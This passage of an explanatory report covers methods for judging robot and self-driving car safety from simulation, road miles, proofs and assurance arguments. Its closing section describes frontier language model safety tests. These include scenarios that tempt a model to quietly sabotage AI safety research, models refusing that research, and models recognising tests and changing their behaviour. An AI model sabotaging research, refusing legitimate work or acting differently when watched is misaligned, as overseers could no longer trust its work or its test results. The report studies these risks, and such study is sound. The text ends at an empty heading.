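Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their version of the correction SureSim. The tester draws cases at random from the intended conditions of use and runs all of them in simulation. The tester then repeats a few on the real robot, with the same object in the same place, so that each real trial has a simulated partner. In the method's simplest form, the estimate of the robot's average real score is

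(1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where f(x) is the simulated score in case x and y is the real score. The first sum runs over N cases that the tester only simulates, and the second over n paired cases.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 700 of 1,000 simulated handovers, or 70 percent. The tester then runs 50 more cases both in simulation and in reality, and the robot succeeds in 37 of the simulated runs (74 percent) and 44 of the real ones (88 percent). The simulator underestimates success by 14 points in these paired cases, so the estimated real success rate is 70 + 14, or 84 percent. This is lower than 88 percent because the 50 cases seem to have been slightly easier than usual, judging by the robot's higher success rate on them in simulation.

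The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. On average, the first term equals the simulator's mean score and the second equals the real mean minus the simulator's mean, so adding them leaves the real mean, however inaccurate the simulator is. The idea comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which used it to correct the predictions of machine-learning systems without assuming anything about how the systems work.

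### When the correction helps

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Its variance, the average squared distance from the true value, is

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

whereas the variance from n real trials alone is Var(y)/n. Simulated runs are cheap, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The correction then helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If σ_y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and ρ is the correlation between them,

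Var(y − f) = σ_y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_yσ_f

If both sets of scores have the same variance σ², this variance becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to a fifth, so 60 paired trials give as precise an estimate as 300 real trials alone. With no correlation, the variance doubles, so the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

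This correlation differs from the very high ones that developers of learned simulators report. The figure of 0.989 for *RoboWorld* is based on the average scores of eight policies, whereas SureSim requires a simulator that predicts which cases will go badly for a single policy. A simulator could rank eight policies perfectly and still not predict which mugs one of them will drop. Realistic images do not guarantee a useful correlation either. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking a simulator with paired measurements instead of relying on how real it looks.

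### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies for controlling a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. The other, π0, is a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further on seven objects. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and rebuilt the robot, table and cameras in a simulator. They scored each trial from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success).

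Each experiment used 60 paired cases and 90 percent confidence intervals. The saving was measured by calculating how many real trials would be needed, on their own, to give an equally narrow interval.

| Policy | Correlation | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | About 25% |
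| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | About 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16, or by 14.4 percent. Based on the variances, 60 pairs with unlimited simulation should be as informative as about 116 real trials (60 × 0.104/0.054), but here they were only as informative as about 80. This is probably partly because SureSim's intervals are guaranteed to hold even for small samples, which makes them wider.

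The two π0 experiments differ only in whether they include a fourth starting position, which was harder both in reality and in simulation. Leaving it out removed the correlation. The simulator evidently reproduced the contrast between easy and hard positions, but not the smaller differences among the easy ones. The average real score was 0.98, so there was also very little variation to predict. This is a problem for safety testing, because a system that is nearly ready for release should have few failures.

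Running more simulations can't make up for a poor match between simulated and real results. In the experiment with four positions, Badithela and colleagues increased the number of simulated cases to 50,000, reusing their roughly 2,100 simulated objects. The interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000 cases, at a limit set by the variation in the 60 paired differences. Chen, Mahboob and Weng, in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, criticise methods of this kind because abundant simulation doesn't bring proportional gains. They instead weight each real trial based on how well a set of simulators predicts its result. This can reduce the overall error, but the weights can introduce a bias.

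*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) checked the paired correction against a much larger set of real trials. The task was to grasp an E-shaped object, with 1,000 simulated runs for each of two policies.

| Policy | Three estimates from 20 real trials each | The same estimates after correction | Success rate in 300 real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60% |

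The correction reduced the largest error from 10 points to 6 for π0.5, and from 5.3 to 3.3 for π0. These results are encouraging, but three sets of trials per policy are too few to measure the improvement well. Even the 300 trials leave an uncertainty of about five points either way.

### Giving the simulator less weight

SureSim always adds the simulator's results at full weight, so a poor simulator can make the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) removes most of this risk by choosing the weight from the data. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does the same for robots and cars. It multiplies each simulated score by a number β and shows that, with the best β and unlimited simulation, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of real trials alone, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real scores. Any correlation then helps. A correlation of 0.5, which gives no benefit at full weight,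 reduces the variance by 25 percent.

Their best result came from a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives. Simulated and real measurements of how close a car came to other vehicles at junctions had a correlation of 0.995, so 138 real recordings plus 781 simulated ones were as informative as 807 real recordings. The correlation was probably so high because each simulation began from a recording of the same policy driving through the same scene. For a four-legged robot trying to walk at a set speed, the correlation was only 0.07, and adding simulated runs reduced the variance of the estimate by less than half a percent.

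The tester has to estimate the best weight from the same small number of real trials, and Badithela and colleagues warn that the resulting intervals may contain the true value less often than they should. They saw signs of this when they used one simulator to predict the results of another, and the problem could get worse as they added simulations. A tester who needs a guarantee may therefore prefer SureSim's wider intervals.

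### Which cases the estimate covers

All these methods assume that the sampled cases represent real use. Badithela and colleagues had no list of every object the robot might meet, so their 120 objects had to represent the full range. They took the extra simulated objects from a different collection, which they filtered for objects that resembled the real ones.

Their figures suggest this may have mattered. In the π0 experiment with four positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 for the paired objects and 0.772 for the extra ones. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the robot's average real score was 0.825. If the extra objects were harder than the paired ones, the correction introduced an error of nearly 0.05, which the confidence interval doesn't account for. Car testers face a similar problem when they mostly record interesting or dangerous scenes.

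*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), a successor to these methods, doesn't need pairs. It trains a neural network to predict real scores from any related data, such as results from earlier software versions or other countries, then corrects the predictions using real results kept out of training. Old data can make the estimate more precise but can't bias it. This could help with Waymo's problem of pooling miles from different software releases, since nobody has to decide how relevant the old miles are.

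One test used results for a driving policy in the United States to help estimate its average error in Germany, and the method reduced the variance of the estimate by 15 to 20 percent. Another test used data from five earlier versions of a policy to help evaluate a sixth. The variance fell by 38.4 percent, although a detailed simulation replaced real driving in that test. The final estimate still requires a sample of cases from the place where the car will operate.

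These methods also estimate averages, whereas safety often depends on rare events. If a robot fails dangerously in one case in 10,000, even a thousand paired trials will probably contain no such failure, so they can't show whether the simulator predicts failures in the right cases. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, still reports that SureSim reduces the number of hardware trials needed by only 20 to 25 percent. That is useful for a laboratory that runs 80 trials, but it would make little difference to a company that needs to drive 275 million miles.

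### Earlier verification as a prior belief

That distance comes from the 3/n bound, which uses only the miles driven. But a company presumably has some reason to think its car is safe before putting it on the road. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) takes this into account with conservative Bayesian inference, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops the method further.

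In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor gives a probability to every possible death rate before the trials, then updates these probabilities with the results. Few people could justify a starting distribution, or prior, in such detail, and when the trials produce no deaths, the conclusion depends heavily on it. Assessors often choose a prior for mathematical convenience, which can make the conclusion more optimistic than they intended.

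The conservative method requires much less from the assessor. The assessor states a confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε, and gives a lowest possible rate, such as one death in 10¹⁵ miles. The lowest rate is above zero because even a car with perfect software can have a tyre fail. Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method uses whichever gives the lowest final confidence that the death rate is below the required limit, p.

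Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst case has only two points. For a record without deaths, it puts probability θ at ε, the highest rate that meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p. A much higher rate would be less of a threat to the claim, because a clean record would soon make it implausible. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

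θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

To reach a confidence of c, the car therefore needs about

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

miles without a death. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal is a car 100 times safer. The assessor is 90 percent confident that the car meets this goal and wants 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The logarithm is ln 2.11, or 0.747, and dividing it by 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ gives 69 million miles. The prior belief has saved 206 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars that would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles could finish in just over three.

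Unlike the 3/n bound, this result is a probability about the car's death rate. An assessor who accepts the prior should now be at least 95 percent sure that the car is no more dangerous than a human driver.

The method is more practical when the requirement is less strict. If a farm vehicle must fail less than once in 1,000 miles, an assessor who is 90 percent confident that it is ten times better than required needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, instead of about 3,000.

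### How much depends on the prior

The formula also shows how sensitive the answer is to θ. Zhao and colleagues give the distances for 10 and 90 percent, and the same formula gives the others.

| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
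| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with 95 percent confidence already has the confidence they want, so they don't need to test the car. In the main example, the 69 million miles raise the guaranteed confidence only from 90 to 95 percent, so most of the assurance comes from whatever justified the initial 90 percent. The method makes conservative assumptions about everything the assessor leaves unstated, but it doesn't check whether θ is justified.

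The goal of being 100 times safer matters less. With a goal of ten times safer and the same 90 percent confidence, the distance rises only to 76 million miles. An assessor should probably choose the more modest goal, which is easier to defend. But no number of clean miles can then support a claim that the car is safer than the goal, because the prior contains no information about rates below it.

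A prior that reduces the miles required when there are no deaths can increase them once deaths occur. To show a death rate 20 percent below the human one after 43 deaths, an assessor with the 90 percent prior would need 78.9 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion for an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely. Deaths are strong evidence against the belief that the car is extremely safe, and the worst-case prior includes no moderately safe alternative.

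Changing the software or the place of use can also require more testing. Suppose a car has driven 69 million death-free miles in one city and the company wants to make the same claim in another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further miles. At 99 percent confidence it needs another 19 million, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million. This is more than the 69 million it would need if the assessor started again with the original 90 percent prior, because the assessor has replaced a direct belief about the car's safety in the new city with a weaker one, that it is probably no worse there than in the old city. The same figures apply to a new software version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and requires the testing to use the same version of the software.

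These calculations also treat each mile as independent, which is doubtful for cars that run the same software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method for assessors who doubt this assumption. It finds that more testing is needed after several failures in a row than after the same number of separate failures.

### Where the confidence could come from

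Zhao and colleagues don't expect anyone to be 90 percent confident in a large neural network. They suggest relying on a simpler safety system around it, such as a monitor that can bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods, including formal proof. The assessor would then take the fraction of similar, similarly verified systems that turned out to be free of dangerous faults, and lower it somewhat out of caution. Successful simulated driving could raise it again. They acknowledge that how to support strong enough beliefs still "requires investigation".

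Such a belief could have been badly wrong for BERT 2. The first formal model of the handover gave a success rate of 99.9995 percent, and an assessor could easily have taken this as grounds for 90 percent confidence that fewer than one handover in 1,000 fails. The trials would soon have corrected the mistake, because 12 handovers out of 100 failed. For fatal crashes, correcting a mistaken prior might take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, so the prior could remain uncorrected until long after the car's release.

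An assessor must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If engineers tuned a simulator with road-test data, and the simulator's results helped justify the prior, those road tests shouldn't count again as new miles.

The most useful evidence for a prior would be a record of how often verified systems later turned out to have dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini regretted in 2011 that nobody was keeping one. Even a good record might leave a lot of uncertainty. If 46 of 50 comparable safety systems (92 percent) had proved free of dangerous faults in service, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 80 to 97 percent. The formula requires about 140 million death-free miles at the low end of that range and none at the high end.

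## When agreement between methods justifies more confidence

An assessor who lacks a good record of comparable systems can still ask for two kinds of evidence. If a proof and a long test both support the claim that a system is safe, it seems natural to trust the claim more than if only one did. British engineers have long relied on this idea. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station used a two-part argument about the software of its main protection system, and a UK defence standard suggested combining logical proof with statistical testing.

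Engineers call each line of evidence a leg, and the combined argument a multi-legged argument. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) extended their 2003 paper and developed a first theory of how much confidence a second leg adds. They warn against expecting too much from it, and cite a study of how physicists measured constants such as the speed of light. Many groups checked one another's work for more than a century, yet the physicists were still overconfident about the accuracy of their values.

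### Doubt about assumptions

Suppose a tester puts 4,603 demands to a reactor's protection software, each a situation in which it has to act, and it never fails. If the tester's assumptions are right, this gives 99 percent confidence that the software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The main assumption is that the test demands resemble real ones. If the tester is only 99 percent sure of that, and cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumption is, the doubt about the claim rises from 1 percent to about 2. In general it is at most

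a(1 − p) + p

where a is the doubt that would remain if the assumptions were true, and p is the probability that they are false. More testing reduces a but not p.

The part of a safety argument that rests on formal proof has no statistical doubt. If the program provably meets its formal specification, and the specification correctly expresses what the engineers need, the claim is true. The doubt is therefore just the probability that the specification is wrong.

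With both legs, the claim can be false only if the specification is wrong. In that case the tests may still support the claim, leaving a doubt of a, or their assumptions may be false too, leaving no support at all. If r is the probability that both sets of assumptions are false, and p is now the probability that the specification is wrong, the doubt is at most

a(p − r) + r

Suppose a is 0.1, and each leg's assumptions have a 10 percent chance of being false. Testing alone then gives 81 percent confidence and proof alone gives 90. The confidence from two legs depends on how often their assumptions fail together:

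| Probability that both sets of assumptions are false | Two test legs | A test leg and a proof leg |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 10% (always false together) | 81% | 90% |

Bloomfield and Littlewood give four of these figures, and the 94.5 and 90 percent figures follow from the formula. For two test legs, they cautiously assume that two valid tests give no more confidence than one. If the assumptions always fail together, using both legs gives no more confidence than using the better one alone. Extra testing can't remove the shared doubt. In the middle row, proof and testing together give 94.5 percent confidence, and even unlimited testing would raise that only to 95 percent.

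The legs also depend on each other because one failure in testing weakens both. It refutes a proof that the software has no faults of that kind, so the tests must support the claim alone. They then need 6,635 successful demands for the same confidence, instead of the 4,603 needed with no failures.

### A shared faulty requirement

Two very different methods can easily share an assumption. Suppose a team writes a requirement that a driverless car must never cross a cycle lane while a cyclist is in it, but forgets about cyclists coming out of driveways. Engineers prove that the software meets a formal version of this requirement. Testers use the same requirement to write a test oracle, the program or procedure that decides whether each test passed. If the car cuts off a cyclist coming out of a driveway, the oracle still records a pass, so the tests support the same wrong conclusion as the proof.

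More proof would not reveal an error in the specification, because a proof shows only that the program meets its specification. Even teams that work from different documents may make related mistakes. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that a false assumption in one leg of an argument suggests that the engineers don't understand the problem well, which is a reason to doubt their other assumptions.

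Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled this with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which uncertain quantities influence which others, with probabilities attached. In their model, a wrong specification makes both a wrong oracle and a bad system more likely. They also made the pessimistic assumptions that every system passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

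In one set of examples, the specification and the oracle each have an 80 percent chance of being right. The system passes verification and then 4,602 tests. The table shows how much doubt remains that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000.

| Probability that specification and oracle are both wrong | Proof alone | Tests alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 12.3% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
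| 10% | 12.3% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 20% (always wrong together) | 12.3% | 8.8% | 10.4% |

Littlewood and Wright report the middle row, and the other rows follow from their formula. Adding a successful proof halves the doubt left by the tests when errors are independent, but increases it when errors always coincide. Littlewood and Wright also noticed this increase, but thought such a strong link between the errors might be implausible.

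A search for more extreme cases found one in which confidence starts at 80 percent. It rises to 99.96 percent after 10,006 successful tests alone and to 96.6 percent after a successful proof alone, but to only 96.7 percent after both.

This happens because a successful proof is evidence that the specification is wrong. The imaginary expert in this example is almost certain that the specification is right, but thinks that a flawless program is very unlikely. Verification would therefore succeed less than 1 percent of the time if the specification is right, but always if it is wrong. A success raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.03 percent to almost 4 percent. In this example, a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, so the test results also lose much of their value as evidence.

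Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs, and some of the numbers in this example look odd. The result also depends on the pessimistic assumption that any system will pass if the specification is wrong. Still, rechecking the requirement seems sensible when a system passes a proof that its engineers expected it to fail.

In their most favourable example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12 percent, and the two together leave 4.5 percent. They describe the errors as positively linked, but their figures imply the opposite. The probability that the specification and the oracle are both wrong is 10 percent, but it would be 17.5 percent if the errors were independent. With independent errors, the same formula gives a doubt of 6.9 percent. Part of the improvement therefore comes from assuming that the two legs tend not to fail together.

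Engineers can try to achieve this by choosing legs with different weaknesses. For the cycle lane, one team could write the specification from the design documents, while a second team that hasn't seen the specification writes the oracle from crash reports. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect a drawback, since legs that assume less will probably need more evidence.

### Surviving an attempt at refutation

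Engineers often describe agreement between methods as corroboration. Schwammberger and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the word. In ordinary speech, one result corroborates another if the two are consistent, and this is how Webster and colleagues used the term for the handover robot BERT 2. The philosopher Karl Popper more strictly required that someone had seriously tried to refute a claim and failed. The handover models don't meet this condition because the team had fitted them to the trials, so the models and trials could hardly have disagreed.

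A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference. An engineer is 90 percent confident that a proof's assumptions hold on real roads. Ordinary simulated driving would expose a false assumption only 5 percent of the time, so a clean result raises the engineer's confidence to just 90.5 percent. If a simulation designed to break the assumptions would expose a false one 80 percent of the time, a clean result raises it to 97.8. (Popper himself did not think of corroboration as a probability.)

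For automated vehicles, Schwammberger and colleagues propose using proofs to choose simulations that could refute them. Testers would simulate cases:

- at the edges of what the proof assumes about roads and traffic;
- at the edges of the starting conditions for which engineers proved the car safe;
- where proofs of separate properties call for conflicting actions.

The earlier proof about the cycle lane assumed that every cyclist is visible for one full time step before reaching the car's path, which is a good assumption to test. A tester could simulate cyclists who are visible for exactly one step, then for nine-tenths of a step, then for half. If the car still stops in time, its safety doesn't depend on the assumption being exactly true. If it hits a cyclist who was visible for nine-tenths of a step, engineers need to find out how often real cyclists appear that late.

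The team turns the UK Highway Code into program checks to detect conflicts. When turning left, for instance, the car must signal, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross and stay behind any cyclist. A simulated junction with both a pedestrian and a cyclist tests these rules together.

Schwammberger and colleagues propose a plan but report no results from it. The plan would fail if the simulator shared the proof's assumptions, for example because its cyclists never used driveways. Real trials can avoid that problem. Track tests by Fremont and colleagues produced a near miss in a case that had been safe in simulation.

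### A swarm in a cloakroom

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, extended the handover approach to a group of five robots. In a mock cloakroom 3.7 metres square, each robot wandered at random until it found one of three carriers (small platforms for coats and bags), then lifted it and took it to a deposit area. To keep a fire exit clear, robots were never allowed to enter a red zone in front of it, and only one at a time could enter the surrounding amber zone.

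The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one, and five with real robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds. The real robots ran the same code as those in the detailed simulator, and separate cameras tracked their positions so errors in the robots' own sensors couldn't bias the results.

| Average time per trial | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
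| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

All the methods showed that the swarm breaks the fire exit requirement. Abeywickrama and colleagues value this consistency because it helps developers justify the cost of a redesign. But the real trials alone would have established the violation. The agreement was also easy to predict. The robots moved at random and had no information about where the exit was, so almost any reasonable model would have shown some of them entering the red zone. The methods disagreed considerably on how long the robots stayed there, which was harder to predict.

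The formal model adds little independent evidence on this requirement. The team averaged the simulated trials, divided the 200 seconds into 200 steps and used the results to build models for PRISM, the model checker used in the handover study. They present this as a strength because it keeps the models consistent with the simulations. In the model based on the detailed simulator, a robot is in the red zone for 46 of the 200 steps, which is almost certainly the simulator's 46 seconds again and not an independent estimate. In the model based on the simple simulator, the figure is 14 steps. If the simulators underestimate the danger, models built from their data will too, however thoroughly PRISM searches them.

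This matters less for a swarm that fails than for one that passes, because one robot in the red zone is enough to refute the claim that robots never enter it. If all five real trials had been clean, the true share of trials with a violation could still have been as high as 45 percent, by the usual 95 percent confidence bound. Clean results from PRISM would not have lowered that bound, because they would only have repeated the simulations.

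The formal work was more useful for finding design problems. It showed that the simulated robots spent more time avoiding obstacles than doing their job, which could leave them stuck. The verification engineers also noticed that the simple simulator had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one.

### The United Nations method for automated driving

The UN's rules for automated driving require more kinds of evidence than any of these studies used. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* gives the approach's official name as the New Assessment/Test Method. Besides simulation, track tests and road trials, it includes an audit of the company's safety management system, which must cover the car's whole life. After release, the company must monitor the cars and report on their performance, using data that each car must record.

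The safety case has to combine all five kinds of evidence. According to meeting records collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

The vote in June 2026 covered two legal instruments. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries may write into their own law, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, part of a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. According to a United Nations treaty notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft of Regulation 185 on 28 July, and it will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months. It was therefore still pending in early December 2026, although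 UN News had reported in June that the new framework should enter into force in about a month.

Manufacturers have to show that their simulators are credible. A June 2026 amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require them to document what each set of simulation tools is for and identify its limitations. Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests, on a track or in simulation. According to a European Commission note, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors may choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case, and simulated tests should stay within what the tools can do.

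These confirmatory tests come closest to Popper's meaning, because someone other than the manufacturer can look for cases that would refute its claims. The other parts are less independent than one would expect from their number, because the manufacturer's description of where the car will drive shapes the simulations, the track tests and the road trials. If that description leaves out an unusual kind of construction closure, all three may miss the same danger.

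Monitoring after release is probably the most independent part of the evidence, since real traffic isn't limited to scenarios someone listed in advance. It revealed Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones, but only after the company's cars were already driving among the workers.

### Putting a number on confidence

An assessor must still decide how confident to be in a whole safety case, which may contain hundreds of claims. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, propose a way to calculate this. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building a safety case as a tree, with evidence at the bottom and the main safety claim at the top. Assessors first check that each claim follows logically from the ones below it and look for specific reasons the argument might be wrong. They resolve any problems before they assign probabilities to the evidence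 and work upwards.

At each step, the calculation depends on how the supporting claims relate to one another. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with three supporting claims, held with 90, 85 and 80 percent confidence:

| How the three claims support the main claim | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their relationship is unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
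| All are needed, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Average, weighted 50, 30 and 20 percent | 86.5% |
| They address the same concerns | Highest confidence | 90% |
| They address the main claim in independent ways | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

With the same three starting figures, the remaining doubt ranges from 0.3 percent to 45 percent, a factor of 150. Judging the relationship correctly can therefore matter far more than deciding whether a claim deserves 85 or 90 percent confidence.

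Bloomfield and Rushby apply the last calculation to a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives an assessor 95 percent confidence in the claim, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90 percent. The doubts are 5 and 10 percent, and their product is 0.5 percent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 percent. They then multiply this by the assessor's confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent. If that is 90 percent, the result is 89.5 percent.

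This is lower than the 95 percent from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from this that diversity adds little when the methods may not be independent, but the calculation seems too pessimistic, because their own rule would still allow 95 percent if the methods overlapped completely. Using 95 percent as the fallback gives an overall confidence of about 99 percent.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 earlier ways of calculating confidence and showed that all of them could produce implausible results. One of their objections is that an average can hide a serious weakness. If a safety case covers 20 equally important hazards, with 99 percent confidence about 19 of them and 10 percent about the last, the average is still almost 95 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors would already have rejected the argument, because nobody could accept a claim as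 true with only 10 percent confidence in it. That is a fair answer, but it means that the protection comes from the logical review rather than the confidence calculation.

Graydon and Holloway also object that the result can depend on how someone divides the argument. Two claims held with 95 and 50 percent confidence average 72.5 percent. Splitting the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95 percent, raises the average to 90.9 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this contrived, since a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. An honest assessor would probably lower the confidence to match, but a manufacturer that wanted approval might not.

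Most practitioners in the surveys and interviews that Bloomfield and Rushby cite show little enthusiasm for numerical methods, and some doubt that anyone can reduce a nuanced judgement to a number. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the seals. But a number might have prevented confusion before the Bay of Pigs invasion, when officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways.

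Bloomfield and Rushby want numbers to supplement the other reviews, mainly by helping people compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth gathering. They demonstrate this with a belief network similar to Littlewood and Wright's, using probabilities that they admit were "plucked from the air". In this network, an incorrect system has a 33 percent chance of passing its tests, largely because the oracle is unreliable. If the engineers first make sure the specification is clear enough to test against, the chance falls to 13 percent. Neither figure describes a real system, but the comparison suggests checking the specification before running more tests.

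## Safety tests of frontier models in constructed scenarios

Developers and government institutes often test a frontier language model by placing it in an invented situation where it could do harm and seeing whether it does. They do this because nobody knows how to write a complete specification for a model that may receive almost any request, whereas engineers can at least try to write one for a reactor's protection software.

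### How a scenario test is built

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a detailed example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage research on AI safety.

Each test uses a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, to give the model the role of a coding assistant working inside Anthropic. The model also gets tools for working with code, but they aren't connected to a real computer. A second language model, the auditor, makes up what each tool returns and writes the messages from the supposed colleague. This setup comes from Petri, an open-source testing tool.

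The task then includes a temptation. For example, a researcher might ask the assistant for training data that will make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and mention that the assistant is that model. The assistant could quietly write data that doesn't work.

Another language model grades each transcript using notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in that scenario. Like any test oracle, it can be wrong. It flagged a small share as sabotage, but people reviewed some of these and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the tested model had a reasonable excuse for imperfect work.

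The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try another approach if the model refuses or suspects a test. This makes the results harder to count. If a model mentions a test in the first version of a conversation but not in the second, the rate of suspicion is 100 percent if any version counts, 50 percent if the versions are averaged, and zero if only the final version counts. Souly and colleagues report all three measures.

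### What the scenarios cover

In constructed scenarios, testers can study rare and severe situations without waiting for them to occur, such as a researcher asking a model to help replace itself. They can also change one feature at a time. Souly and colleagues varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the model's own replacement was at stake, and whether the model worked alone. They found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help. How often the models refused depended largely on the purpose of the research, while the threat of replacement made no overall difference.

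Covering a set of constructed scenarios can't show how often a behaviour occurs in use. Suppose a model sabotages five of 100 invented projects. If one real project in 10,000 contained a similar temptation, and the model behaved the same way there, it would sabotage one real project in 200,000. In driving simulations, testers can use importance sampling to correct for over-representing rare events, because they have at least an estimate of how often cyclists shoot out of driveways. There is no comparable estimate of how often real research projects contain a temptation to sabotage them.

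OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes tests of how the model treats users under 18. The tests concentrate on difficult cases, and OpenAI warns readers not to take the scores as estimates of how often problems occur in typical use.

A clean result also applies only to the scenarios tested. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught, or only after a trigger the tests didn't include.

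### When the model recognises the test

A language model, unlike a car's brakes, may work differently in a test than in ordinary use if the wording of the scenario reveals that it is a test. In 2024, while searching a long document, Claude 3 Opus wrote that an out-of-place sentence might be there to check whether it was paying attention.

According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models distinguish tests from real conversations. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models to identify the tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts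 in which a model acted as an agent using tools.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer transcripts and 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google groups. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

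More recently, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated safety tests, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). A grader judged that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic's report gives little idea of whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

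### From noticing to acting

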